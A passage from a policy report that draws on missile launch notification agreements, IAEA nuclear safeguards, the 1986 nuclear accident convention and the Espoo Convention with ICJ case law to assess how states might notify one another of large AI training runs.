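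The best-documented failures involve the two most important members, the United States and Russia. The United States helped to write the Code but sent no launch notices under it until June 2010, more than seven years after signing. It was waiting for the Moscow centre and its enlarged system of notices, on which it wanted to base the Code's own. Russia began sending notices in 2004 and stopped in 2008, complaining among other things that the United States was not complying. The two countries therefore never sent notices to the other members at the same time during the Code's first seven years. The United States began partly to encourage Russia to resume. The Foundation for Strategic Research's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) describes both countries as now meeting their obligations under the Code, but Alberque and colleagues could not confirm this from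 open sources.

Throughout those years, Washington and Moscow continued to notify each other under the 1988 agreement, so the existence of a voluntary code did not weaken the binding one. The voluntary Code had more trouble, because its two leading members already had what they most needed from each other and could withhold notices from everyone else as a bargaining tool. Maitre and Meyzonnade also list the existing bilateral agreements among the obstacles to the Code's launch notices.

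The legal design helped the tiers coexist. The Code expressly allows members to add bilateral or regional measures, and the 1988 agreement does not affect either party's other obligations. A state may therefore have to notify its rival of a test by a legal deadline while also sending a similar notice, which has no deadline, to 144 other members of the Code.

### Missile states outside the Code

China, North Korea, Pakistan, Iran, Israel, Egypt and Syria have not joined the Code. China's absence leaves the largest gap, because it tested more ballistic missiles in 2021 than the rest of the world combined, according to Pentagon figures cited by Alberque and colleagues. Chinese officials object that established missile powers wrote the Code and neglected developing countries, and they would rather discuss the subject at the United Nations. China has also argued that openness reveals more about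 a small nuclear arsenal than a large one. It may fear that American intelligence would know when to watch if it gave advance notice of a test.

Two bilateral agreements fill part of the gap.

| Arrangement | Status | Minimum notice | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States–Soviet Union, 1988 (now Russia) | Legal duty | 24 hours | All intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | Shorter-range missiles launched from land |
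| Hague Code, 2002 | Political promise | None | Ballistic missiles and space rockets | Cruise missiles |
| India–Pakistan, 2005 | Legal duty | 72 hours before a five-day window | Surface-to-surface ballistic missiles | Cruise missiles and launches from submerged submarines |
| Russia–China, 2009 | Legal duty | 24 hours | Space rockets, and ballistic missiles with a range above 2,000 km fired in agreed directions | Missiles fired in other directions, and two launches a year of the sender's choice |

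Russia sought the 2009 agreement because China fired most of its intercontinental tests north or north-east, towards Russian territory. China agreed after long pressure, and the terms help to explain why it accepted a binding duty although Russia had a far larger nuclear arsenal. Both sides keep the notices confidential and can leave out two launches a year, so China can still hide the tests it considers most sensitive. Each side must also report within 48 hours after a launch. In 2020 the two countries extended the agreement for ten years.

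India and Pakistan have a less reliable record. Each complains that the other has failed to announce some tests. The agreement also did not apply to the most dangerous recent launch, in March 2022, when India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. India did not use its hotlines to explain, and took 48 hours to acknowledge the accident.

These agreements leave large gaps. China has no launch-notice agreement with India or the United States, and North Korea belongs to none of the four arrangements.

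### The 1988 duty after New START

The breakdown of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, severely tested the older agreement. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would still respect the treaty's numerical limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree on Need for New Nuclear Arms Treaty* (2026).

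On 1 June 2023 the United States began withholding data on the status and location of its missiles in response to the suspension. Both governments still said they would continue the 1988 notices. Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said the aim was to avoid dangerous escalation, China Daily reported. In November 2024 Russia notified the United States before it fired its new Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The launch was an attack rather than a test, but Russia had an interest in making sure the United States did not mistake the missile's target.

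Because the notices are confidential, the evidence that both sides still comply is indirect. Alberque and colleagues infer compliance from the lack of accusations since New START expired. This inference is fairly strong because each country watches for the other's launches, and the United States has publicly accused Russia of breaking other arms agreements, so it would have had both the evidence and the motive to complain about a missed notice. In August 2026, the Foundation for Strategic Research also described the 1988 agreement as operating.

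The duty survived because it was legally separate from New START and because each side still needed it. If the negotiators of 1988 had left it inside START, its survival would have depended on a treaty about something much more contentious.

### China's notices of 2024 and 2026

On 25 September 2024 China fired an intercontinental missile more than 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific, its first such test there since 1980. It told the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand beforehand, although it had no obligation to. French Polynesia complained that it had received no warning. A Pentagon spokesperson called the notice "a good thing", according to Mothership's *US confirms China gave advance notice of ICBM test fire* (2024). Alberque and colleagues hoped the notice might lead to a formal agreement.

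In the next test, on 6 July 2026, a Chinese submarine fired a missile about 7,000 kilometres from the South China Sea into the South Pacific. *China's SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification* (Rodgers, Lin and Li, 2026) reports that all five states had less than 24 hours' notice in 2024. In 2026 Australia had about 23 hours, but the United States and Japan had only a few. The State Department told The Washington Times (2026) that the notice also lacked details.

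The 24-hour deadline for launch notices appears in the 1988 and 2009 agreements but not in the Hague Code, although the Code's members have privately recommended it (Liang 2026, *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific*). China must therefore give Russia 24 hours' notice of a long-range missile fired in Russia's direction, but it has no duty to notify the United States. Rodgers and colleagues mistakenly fault China for missing a 24-hour deadline in the Code.

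On 11 August the United States and 40 other governments called on all states to give at least 24 hours' notice of launches. Their *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), published by Finland's Foreign Ministry, argues that notices reduce the risk of miscalculation without constraining any country's military development. China's ambassador called the statement political and said that China was not bound by the Code or by its own earlier notices.

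A few months before the submarine test, Chinese diplomats cited the voluntary 2024 notice as proof of transparency at a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state that gives notice only when it chooses can take credit for each notice while denying that it must give the next one. Two tests are a small sample, but they give no sign that repeated notice is becoming a duty.

China does regularly warn pilots and sailors to avoid areas where missiles or debris may fall, and other states can often infer from these warnings that a launch is coming. The warnings therefore partly substitute for launch notices from a state that is not party to a notification agreement. A training run does not endanger ships or aircraft, so a state outside an AI agreement would have no comparable safety reason to announce one.

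### How far the comparison with training runs holds

The 1988 agreement commits the parties to consult about how it is working but does not provide for inspections. It hardly needs them, because satellites can detect a launch within minutes. The other party would notice a missing notification almost at once, and would know a notification was false when the missile landed outside the declared area. Notification mainly helps the recipient understand a launch it would detect anyway.

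Training reverses this relationship. A run may last 100 days, and a rival that can see the data centre can't easily tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Other governments have some ways to observe training, but none that exposes an unannounced run as quickly as a satellite exposes a launch. If a state announces a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then carries out one six times larger, there is no sign as obvious as a missile landing in the wrong place. If the developer keeps the model for internal use, the discrepancy may never become public.

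The good record of the 1988 agreement is therefore weak evidence that states would honestly announce training runs. The Hague Code's record is more worrying, because the United States sent the other members no notices between 2002 and 2010, even though its launches were as visible then as they are now. Detecting a breach does not make the government responsible care about it. In a voluntary tier for AI, a state that failed to send a notice would face little consequence, and the omission would be hard to detect.

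Several features that make missile agreements acceptable would also work badly for AI. Vague notices are enough when satellites can fill in the missing details, but nothing does this for training runs. Russia and China can tolerate two exemptions a year because early-warning systems can still detect the launches. Two exemptions for AI might cover every run that mattered, because there are so few of the largest runs. An AI agreement also couldn't be limited to runs aimed at the other party, as a missile agreement can be limited to launches, because a training run isn't directed at a particular country.

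Timing is easier to adapt. A missile notice is useless if it arrives a day late, but a notice sent a day after a 100-day training run begins still leaves about three months before the run ends. A launch notice is valid for four days. Because developers' schedules slip, an AI agreement could treat an announced start date as valid for longer, perhaps a month, and require a new notice only after that. Governments would then have fewer trivial breaches to argue about.

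The most transferable lesson is to keep a narrow duty separate from a larger bargain. Launch notices outlived New START because they did not depend on agreement about warheads or missile defence. Notices of training runs would have a better chance if they did not depend on agreement about chip exports, which derailed the Geneva talks on AI. Following the example of the 1987 centres, the US–China channel for AI incidents could begin with a short list of messages and a clause allowing both governments to add to it. They could then introduce notices of training runs without negotiating a new institution.

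China refuses to give the advance launch notices that the Hague Code calls for, but it belongs to the 1975 convention on registering space objects and reports its launches under that convention, though only after the fact and every two years. Notification of training runs could likewise start with reports on finished runs, which China might accept before it accepts advance notice. Such reports would at least commit China to figures that other states could later compare with the released models.

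The failure of the Moscow centre is a more awkward precedent for an AI agreement. The 1988 agreement could stay narrow because each side already had its own means of checking. An AI agreement would have to provide some of the checking itself, so it would be more like the shared early-warning system that the United States and Russia never managed to build.

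## Nuclear safeguards: binding duties for some states, voluntary offers for others

An AI agreement that required notices to be verified would resemble nuclear safeguards more than missile launch warnings. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, most states declare their nuclear material and facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which sends inspectors to verify the declarations. In 2025 they carried out almost 3,000 checks at more than 1,400 facilities and other sites, according to the Egyptian news site Sada Elbalad. The treaty deliberately gives its members unequal duties. States without nuclear weapons must declare everything, while the five recognised weapon states choose what to declare.

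### How the treaty divides its members

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China qualify. They promise not to help others acquire nuclear weapons and, in Article VI, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty sets no deadline for disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognises their right to civil nuclear technology and calls on members that have it to share it.

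India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only countries that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so no country can gain that privileged status later. India, which first tested a device in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons.

### The layers of declaration

A state without nuclear weapons signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which it reports how much nuclear material it has, where the material is and how it moves. It also supplies the design of every facility and admits inspectors, who compare its accounts with their own measurements.

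The NPT does not require the weapon states to accept safeguards, but each has made a voluntary offer. The state lists civilian facilities that the IAEA may inspect, the IAEA selects some of them, and the state can later withdraw facilities or material. India, Israel and Pakistan have agreements that cover only particular facilities or supplies, often because a foreign supplier insisted on safeguards before selling them a reactor or fuel.

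A state can add the Additional Protocol to any of these agreements. The IAEA approved the model text in 1997, after inspectors had found a secret weapons programme in Iraq, which had a comprehensive agreement. A state that adopts the protocol must also declare uranium mines, factories for certain components, and related research that uses no nuclear material. It must outline how it plans to develop its nuclear industry over the next ten years. Inspectors can ask to visit further locations at 24 hours' notice. Adoption is optional, but the duties are binding once the protocol is in force.

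| Layer | States in 2025 | What they declare |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement | 182 | All nuclear material in peaceful use and every facility |
| Voluntary offer | 5 | Civilian facilities that the state chooses to list |
| Facility-specific agreement | 3 | Particular facilities or supplies |
| Additional Protocol (on top of one of the above) | 144 | Mines, component factories, related research and ten-year plans |

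The protocol figure comes from the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) and includes 138 states with comprehensive agreements. The other six are the weapon states and India. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* lists Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia as the three NPT members that had no safeguards agreement in force.

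The assurance the IAEA can give depends on which safeguards a state has accepted. For 75 of the 138 states with both a comprehensive agreement and the protocol, it concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in 2025. For the other 63, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still assessing whether they had undeclared activities. For the weapon states, Sada Elbalad reports, it concluded that material at the selected facilities had stayed in peaceful use or had left safeguards as the agreements allow. This provides very little assurance, because a government can remove whatever it no longer wants inspectors to see.

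#### Lighter duties for states with little to declare

Most members have hardly any nuclear material. In mid-2025, 99 of them had a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the duties in a comprehensive agreement. The original version let a state postpone even its first report on its material and suspended the IAEA's right to verify, so the IAEA could not confirm that the state qualified for the exemption. The IAEA's Board of Governors called this a weakness in 2005, and the IAEA no longer draws conclusions about states that keep the original version. Eleven states still had it at the end of 2025.

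The revised version restores the requirement for a first report and the right to inspect. It is unavailable to a state that has a nuclear facility or has decided to build one. An AI regime could similarly ask each state without large clusters to state briefly that it has nothing to notify and to promise to report any plan that would change this.

Among states with comprehensive agreements, how much the IAEA inspects a state also depends on the state's capability. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to obtain enough material for a weapon by each possible route, and inspects most intensively where that time is two years or less. A country with an enrichment plant (which concentrates the type of uranium used in reactors and bombs) is therefore inspected more than one with a small research reactor. The IAEA had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states by mid-2025 and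 will assess its use for the weapon states only later.

### Modified Code 3.1

The nuclear rule closest to advance notice of a training run covers planned facilities. Every comprehensive agreement requires a state to send design information before nuclear material enters a new facility, by a deadline set in Code 3.1 of a technical annex. The original code normally allowed a state to wait until 180 days before the material was due to arrive. In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the Board decided to ask for the information much earlier.

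The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report on Iran, summarises the modified code. The duty begins when the state decides to build a facility or to authorise its construction, whichever comes first. The state sends the design information it has at that point and adds detail as the project moves through preliminary design, construction and commissioning. IAEA staff examine the documents and visit the site to check that the building matches them. They can also plan their cameras and seals before the walls are built.

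Suppose a government approves an enrichment plant on 1 January 2020 and expects the first uranium on 1 July 2026. The original code would require it to submit the design by 2 January 2026, when the plant would be almost finished, while the modified code would require the first information in January 2020, six years earlier.

The earlier deadline also helps other states detect breaches from satellite images. If they find a half-built enrichment plant that is missing from the IAEA's records, they have strong evidence that the government has breached the modified code. Under the original code, the government could truthfully reply that its notice wasn't due yet.

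### Iran's refusal

Iran accepted the modified code in 2003, after an exile group had revealed an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. In 2007 Iran said it would return to the original version, and the IAEA replied that one party could not change the arrangement alone. In September 2009 Iran disclosed a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, days before the American, British and French leaders announced its existence. Iran said it had met the original version's 180-day deadline, but under the modified code the disclosure was years late.

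Iran resumed applying the modified code under its 2015 nuclear deal with six powers. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the code again on 23 February 2021. By June 2026, Iran was the only state with a comprehensive agreement and significant nuclear activities that was not applying the code. The IAEA says it has therefore received no early design information for reactors that Iran announced in 2023, although Iran had chosen their locations by then.

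This hampered inspectors at a third enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day and the visit never took place. Iran's atomic chief had just announced a newly built enrichment site in an "impenetrable location", according to Iran Front Page's *Iran atomic chief*, and this was probably the same plant. If so, Iran had finished the building before the IAEA saw any plans. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026).

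#### What followed

For more than four years, Iran received little more than reminders for refusing to apply the modified code. The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025, but the reason was Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared material and sites. A further Board resolution, adopted on 10 June 2026 by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, stressed that the modified code was a legal obligation but set no penalty for ignoring it.

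The IAEA's statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the United Nations Security Council. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), four governments that sponsored the eventual report acknowledged that the Board had held back at five meetings to give Iran more time. The Board voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, nearly 15 months after the finding, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

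After the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, the Council ordered it to suspend certain nuclear activities and later imposed several rounds of sanctions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says similar action is unlikely now, because Russia and China have vetoes and oppose the referral. The procedure is the same as in 2006, but the permanent members no longer agree to use it. An AI regime that sent breaches to the Council would also depend on their agreement, and both frontier states could veto action against themselves.

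#### Iran's defence

Iran argues that the American and Israeli attacks of 2025 and 2026 have made normal inspections impossible. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, its ambassador, Najafi (2026), cites the treaty law rules on impossibility of performance and fundamental change of circumstances, and notes that the IAEA withdrew its own inspectors for safety. The argument has some force for bombed tunnels in a country at war, but Iran stopped applying the modified code in February 2021, more than four years before the attacks began. Iran could also send a design without anyone entering a damaged site. The IAEA offered to examine the Isfahan plans at the Iranian atomic energy organisation's offices in Tehran, but still did not receive access to them.

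Iran may also have concluded that declaring a facility helps an enemy attack it. Seven of the facilities damaged in June 2025 had contained declared material. The declarations probably did not reveal the targets, since foreign intelligence services already knew about Natanz and Fordow. But inspectors' reports did show what was inside. A government that feared sabotage of a data centre would have a similar reason to leave the centre's location out of a notice about a training run.

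On 13 November 2026 the IAEA reported that it still could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. It proposed a gradual return of inspectors, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran's deputy foreign minister refused access to the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and Iran's conditions are met, the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Inspectors have visited the Bushehr power station, most recently in September.

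### Leaving the treaty

An NPT member can withdraw by giving three months' notice and explaining which extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Its comprehensive agreement and its duty to declare anything end when it leaves. North Korea announced its withdrawal on 10 January 2003, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* (2026), and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. Other states still disagree about whether the withdrawal was valid, but inspectors can't work in the country regardless.

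Iran could also leave the NPT. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported the parliamentary debate on 13 November. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the chairman of the parliament's national security committee has said that withdrawal bills are already registered and that parliament would pass one quickly if the country's leaders decided to leave. This threat weakens the Board's position, because a severe penalty might prompt Iran to withdraw and end the few inspections that remain.

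Three months' notice of withdrawal would be short for an AI treaty. A state could decide on a secret run, announce its withdrawal, spend the three months preparing the data and chips, and then start training without having to tell anyone. If the treaty required 12 months' notice, as the 1988 missile agreement does, the state would have to delay the run for a year or break the treaty.

### The 1986 accident convention

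Safeguards concern planned and continuing activities. Emergencies are covered by a separate treaty, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which states adopted five months after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986. The Soviet government had said nothing publicly about the explosion until a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later.

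The duty applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another state's radiological safety. It covers reactors, fuel and waste sites, transport, and certain uses of radioactive sources. The state where the accident happens must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and, directly or through the IAEA, the countries that may be affected. The convention sets no deadline in hours and no minimum dose, so that state makes the first judgement about whether it has to report.

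The first message gives the time, place and nature of the accident. The state must then supply what it knows about the cause, the likely course of events, the amount and composition of the release, the weather, environmental measurements, and protective measures taken or planned. It must update this information and respond when affected countries request more information or consultation. Each member names a contact point that other states can reach at any hour.

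The duty to report does not cover accidents involving nuclear weapons, but Article 3 lets states report other accidents voluntarily. All five recognised weapon states declared that they would report accidents with nuclear weapons and tests. The same treaty therefore makes reporting binding for some activities and voluntary for others. The voluntary promise is hard to rely on because it covers activities where military secrecy is strongest. When an explosion during a Russian weapons test near Nyonoksa killed several people in August 2019, the Russian nuclear corporation took about two days to confirm that the work involved a radioactive power source.

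The US–China channel on AI incidents could follow the convention's outline, including its trigger, which covers likely harm as well as harm that has already happened. This would also let the two governments make reporting of military AI accidents voluntary at first, without leaving them out altogether. But AI incidents are harder to trace than radiation. Sweden could measure the fallout and use the wind to work out where it had come from, whereas Hugging Face could not tell whose AI agents were in its systems until OpenAI announced it.

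### The dispute over fairness

Critics of the NPT object that it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while barring all other members from having them and requiring those members to accept inspections. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, soon to become India's foreign minister, called this "nuclear apartheid". Treaty members have complained too, and UNODA describes growing frustration at a 2024 meeting among states without nuclear weapons over the lack of progress on disarmament and the weapon states' accountability. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil refused any further restrictions under the NPT until the weapon states moved towards disarmament, and it has not adopted the Additional Protocol.

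Defenders reply that safeguards check whether states are keeping a promise not to build nuclear weapons, which the weapon states never made. Inspectors look for material that a government has diverted to bombs, and finding some in the United States would not show a violation, because the treaty allows the country to have them. They add that states without weapons gain the most from inspections of one another. Argentina, for example, needs to know that Brazil is not building a bomb much more than it needs to know how much nuclear fuel the United States has. Many of these states would be far less secure if their neighbours could build weapons undetected.

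This reply justifies different inspections better than a permanent difference in rights. The states that gave up nuclear weapons did so partly in return for Article VI's promise of disarmament negotiations, but the weapon states still have their arsenals more than half a century later. The offer of technology has also lost some of its value. In 2008 nuclear suppliers agreed to trade with India, which has nuclear weapons and has never joined the NPT, in return for safeguards on its civilian facilities only.

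The voluntary offers began in the 1960s, when West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and expose commercial secrets while American competitors went uninspected. President Johnson responded in 1967 by offering to open American civilian facilities to safeguards as well. The offer had commercial and symbolic value, but nobody expected it to limit American weapons.

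### The same structure for AI

Copying the nuclear structure directly would place the binding duties on the states with the least to notify. If the United States and China could both make voluntary offers, most of the world's AI computing power would fall outside the binding duties. France would have to report every large training run, while the American and Chinese governments could list a few data centres and remove one before using it for a secret project.

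The argument for unequal nuclear duties would not apply to training runs. Nuclear inspectors mainly look for new weapon states, so they can leave existing arsenals to other agreements. Notices of training runs are meant to warn of the next and most capable models, which come from the states that a treaty copying the nuclear structure would exempt. The exemption would make sense only if the treaty were meant to stop other countries from catching up. Those countries would then be helping to preserve the American and Chinese lead, and would presumably want a great deal of technology in return.

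Binding duties would therefore have to fall on the most capable states, even if proposals for an "IAEA for AI" borrow other features from the nuclear agency. A state could enter the binding tier when it hosted a cluster above an agreed size or when one of its developers planned a run above the compute threshold. Other states could have the equivalent of a revised small quantities protocol. Using thresholds would also avoid a fixed cutoff date like the NPT's, so a country that built a large enough cluster in 2030 would take on the same duties as the United States.

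An AI treaty that reversed the NPT's arrangement would be fairer but much harder to obtain. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the NPT and had a shared interest in holding other countries to it. Under a reversed treaty, the strongest members would have to accept duties that weaker members could not force them to perform, so the United States and China would each have to want the other's notices enough to supply its own.

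Modified Code 3.1 is easier to borrow. Its early deadline suits data centres well, because the largest take a long time to build and are hard to hide or move once construction begins. But a developer can plan a training run in weeks and change it at any time, so the first notice would have to be rough, with updates when the developer reserves the chips and again when training starts. The word "decision" would also be hard to apply, because nobody outside a company knows when its managers decided. A treaty could instead tie the first notice to an event that leaves records, such as a signed contract for the computing power.

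## Notice and consultation before hazardous projects: the Espoo Convention and the International Court of Justice

Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a state planning a project that might harm its neighbours must send them its plans and discuss the project with them before deciding whether to proceed. Under nuclear safeguards, by contrast, states send their plans to an international agency. The convention covers environmental damage from projects such as reactors, pipelines and dams. General international law imposes a simpler version of this duty on all states, whatever treaties they have joined. If that version extended to AI, the United States and China would already have to give notice of some training runs.

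The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which also includes the United States and Canada, drew up the Espoo Convention. UNECE describes it in a brochure as the most comprehensive treaty in the world on notice and consultation about major projects. It took effect in 1997 and has 45 parties, according to the UN treaty record. The United States and Russia signed it but never ratified it, and China has not joined.

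### The steps of consultation

In UNECE's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context*, the "party of origin" is the state where a project would take place, and an "affected party" is a state that the project is likely to affect. The procedure runs as follows:

1. An appendix lists types of project, often with a minimum size. A combustion plant, for instance, counts if its heat output is at least 300 megawatts. The duties apply when a listed project is also likely to cause significant harm across a border.
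2. The party of origin notifies any party that it thinks may be affected, as early as possible and no later than it informs its own public. The notice describes the project and its known cross-border effects, and sets a reasonable deadline for a reply.
3. The affected party replies that it wants to take part. If it declines or misses the deadline, the party of origin can continue under its own law alone.
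4. The party of origin provides a study of the likely effects, the alternatives (including not building at all), ways to reduce the harm, and gaps in knowledge. People in the affected country can comment on it.
5. The two governments discuss the alternatives and the ways to reduce harm, within a period that they agree at the start.
6. The party of origin decides. It must take "due account" of the study, the comments and the consultation, and send the affected party its decision with reasons.

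Consultation gives the affected party no veto, so the party of origin can approve a project despite every objection if it has followed the required steps and explained its decision. This follows an older principle, which the Lac Lanoux tribunal applied in 1957 when it held that France had to consult Spain in good faith about diverting water from a shared basin but did not need Spain's consent.

A state that received no notice can ask for information and a discussion. If the two governments disagree about whether significant harm is likely, either can put the question to an inquiry commission without the other's agreement. Each side appoints one expert, and those two choose a third. Romania started the first inquiry in 2004, over a Ukrainian shipping canal in the Danube delta. In July 2006 the commission unanimously found that significant harm was likely, almost two years after Ukraine opened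 the first stage of the canal.

### Nord Stream: a non-party takes part

A state outside the convention can still take part in its procedure, as Russia did for the first Nord Stream gas pipeline. The route ran about 1,220 kilometres under the Baltic Sea, through waters belonging to Russia, Finland, Sweden, Denmark and Germany. These five were the parties of origin, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland were the affected parties. Russia was not bound by the convention but agreed to apply it as far as its own law allowed, according to UiT's *The Nord Stream Pipelines through the Lens of Law and Geopolitics*. It made the same promise for the pipeline's later extension.

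In November 2006 the operator notified the authorities in these countries of the project. The environmental group Bellona reported that public hearings followed elsewhere, but that Russia had still not held any several months later. The operator eventually announced a hearing in Vyborg that would follow Russian law and take the convention into consideration.

Estonia took part, but Eesti.ca's *Ministry of the Environment presented Estonia's position to Finland* reports that its environment ministry complained that the joint report had only a page and a half on cross-border effects on Estonia, and asked Finland to request a full assessment from the developer. Finland approved the route through its waters in November 2009, and construction began in April 2010, nearly three and a half years after the first notice.

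Russia had a practical reason to cooperate. The law of the sea lets any state lay a pipeline on another's continental shelf, but the coastal state must consent to the route, as UiT explains. Russia therefore needed decisions from four governments, all parties to the Espoo Convention. A training run in Texas or Inner Mongolia needs no foreign permit. A developer would be in a position like Russia's only if it rented chips abroad, because the host government could demand notice before allowing the run.

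### Hinkley Point C: a party that did not notify

In March 2013, Britain approved a new nuclear power station at Hinkley Point, on its west coast about 150 miles from Ireland, without notifying other countries. It considered significant harm abroad unlikely. An Irish group, Friends of the Irish Environment, complained to the committee that reviews compliance with the Espoo Convention. The committee reported a "profound suspicion of non-compliance", according to Energy Voice. Phoblacht's *Britain’s failure to consult Irish citizens on nuclear plant breached international law* (2016) reports that by June 2016 the committee had found that Britain failed in its duty to discuss the effects of a possible accident with people in other countries.

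Construction continued in the meantime. The committee could not order a halt, but it invited Britain to consider pausing until it had asked its neighbours whether they wanted to be notified. The committee worried that further work might make any consultation irrelevant, according to a passage quoted by the consumer website SimplySwitch.

The committee's findings then needed the support of the convention's members. They met in Minsk in June 2017 but endorsed no decision, on Hinkley or anything else, according to EUobserver's *Nuclear accountability curbed by EU politics and industry interests* (2017). The following month, more than four years after the project was approved, the UK government (2017) wrote to Germany, still denying any breach but inviting comments on the project's effects.

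France's handling of the Tricastin-1 reactor suggests that Hinkley was not an isolated case. The French regulator extended the reactor's life in June 2023 without a cross-border assessment. The committee found France in non-compliance in November 2025, and the members are due to consider the finding in December 2026, according to Joint Project's *Lifetime extension of Tricastin-1 was found to be in non-compliance* (2025). Britain and France are wealthy democracies with experienced regulators, and a public nuclear project is impossible to hide. If even they can go years without a final ruling, an AI treaty with the same procedure would do little to deter a government from skipping notice of a 100-day run.

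The Hinkley dispute was largely about how to treat an improbable disaster. A severe reactor accident is very unlikely, but its effects could reach far beyond Ireland. A committee under a separate treaty, the Aarhus Convention on public participation, also examined Hinkley. It said that authorities must consider the size of an accident's effects even if the risk is very small, according to The Consultation Institute's *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention*. The same disagreement would arise over AI, with much less engineering evidence to settle it.

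### The duty that binds non-parties

Customary international law consists of rules that states generally follow and accept as law, and it binds even states that have signed no treaty on the subject. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court for disputes between states, has developed a customary duty to prevent serious environmental harm across borders, which includes notice and consultation. Three judgments define when a state must give notice.

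| Judgment | Project | Ruling on notice |
|---|---|---|
| *Pulp Mills*, 2010 | Two Uruguayan pulp mills on a river shared with Argentina | Uruguay broke its duty by authorising the mills first |
| Costa Rica v. Nicaragua, 2015 | Nicaraguan dredging of a border river | No duty, because there was no risk of significant harm |
| The same | A Costa Rican road beside the river | No ruling, because Costa Rica had skipped the earlier step of assessing the risk |
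| *Silala*, 2022 | Small Bolivian works near a river that flows into Chile | No duty, because there was no risk of significant harm |

In the ICJ's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), a 1975 treaty between the two countries required Uruguay to inform their joint river commission about the mills before granting the first environmental permit. The Court found that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties but not its duty to protect the river. It held that declaring the breach was a sufficient remedy, and the one completed mill kept operating. The judgment has wider importance because the Court stated that general international law now requires an impact assessment when an industrial project may cause significant harm across a border.

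The ICJ's *Certain Activities and Construction of a Road* (2015) sets out the customary duties in order. A state planning an activity that could harm another's environment must first find out whether there is a risk of significant harm. If there is, it must carry out an impact assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify the other state and consult it in good faith, where this is necessary to decide how to prevent or reduce the risk.

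Because notice comes last, a state that neglects the earlier steps can avoid a ruling on notice. Costa Rica's road ran along the river for 108 kilometres, about half of it within 100 metres of the bank. The Court found a risk of significant harm and held that Costa Rica should have assessed it before building. Having found that breach, the Court saw no need to decide whether Costa Rica should also have notified Nicaragua. A government that never assessed its developers' plans would likewise be at fault for that failure, but might escape a finding that it had failed to give notice.

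In the ICJ's *Status and Use of the Silala* (2022), Chile argued that states must share information about any planned measure that might affect a shared river, even if the effect was beneficial. The Court held that customary law requires notice only of activities that pose a risk of significant harm, and that Bolivia's works posed no such risk.

#### The International Law Commission's articles

The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts and clarifies international law, set out a fuller procedure in 2001. Its articles on preventing transboundary harm are not a treaty, though courts and scholars often cite them. Under Article 8, a state that finds a risk must notify the states likely to be affected. It must then wait up to six months for their response before deciding whether to authorise the activity. If consultation produces no agreement, the state can still go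 ahead but must take the others' interests into account. A state that suspects it should have been notified can request notification, and the other state must give a documented explanation if it refuses.

The Commission also defined the threshold more exactly than the Court's early judgments did. The risk can be a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disastrous harm. "Significant" means more than detectable, but the harm need not be serious. A one-in-two chance of polluting a stretch of river could therefore qualify, as could a one-in-10,000 chance of a reactor disaster, but a one-in-10,000 chance of slight pollution would not.

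#### What the 2025 climate opinion adds

In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the Court confirmed that the care states must take depends on both the probability and the severity of harm, and increases as either rises. The Court also expects more from states with greater capabilities, which is the reverse of the nuclear treaty's approach.

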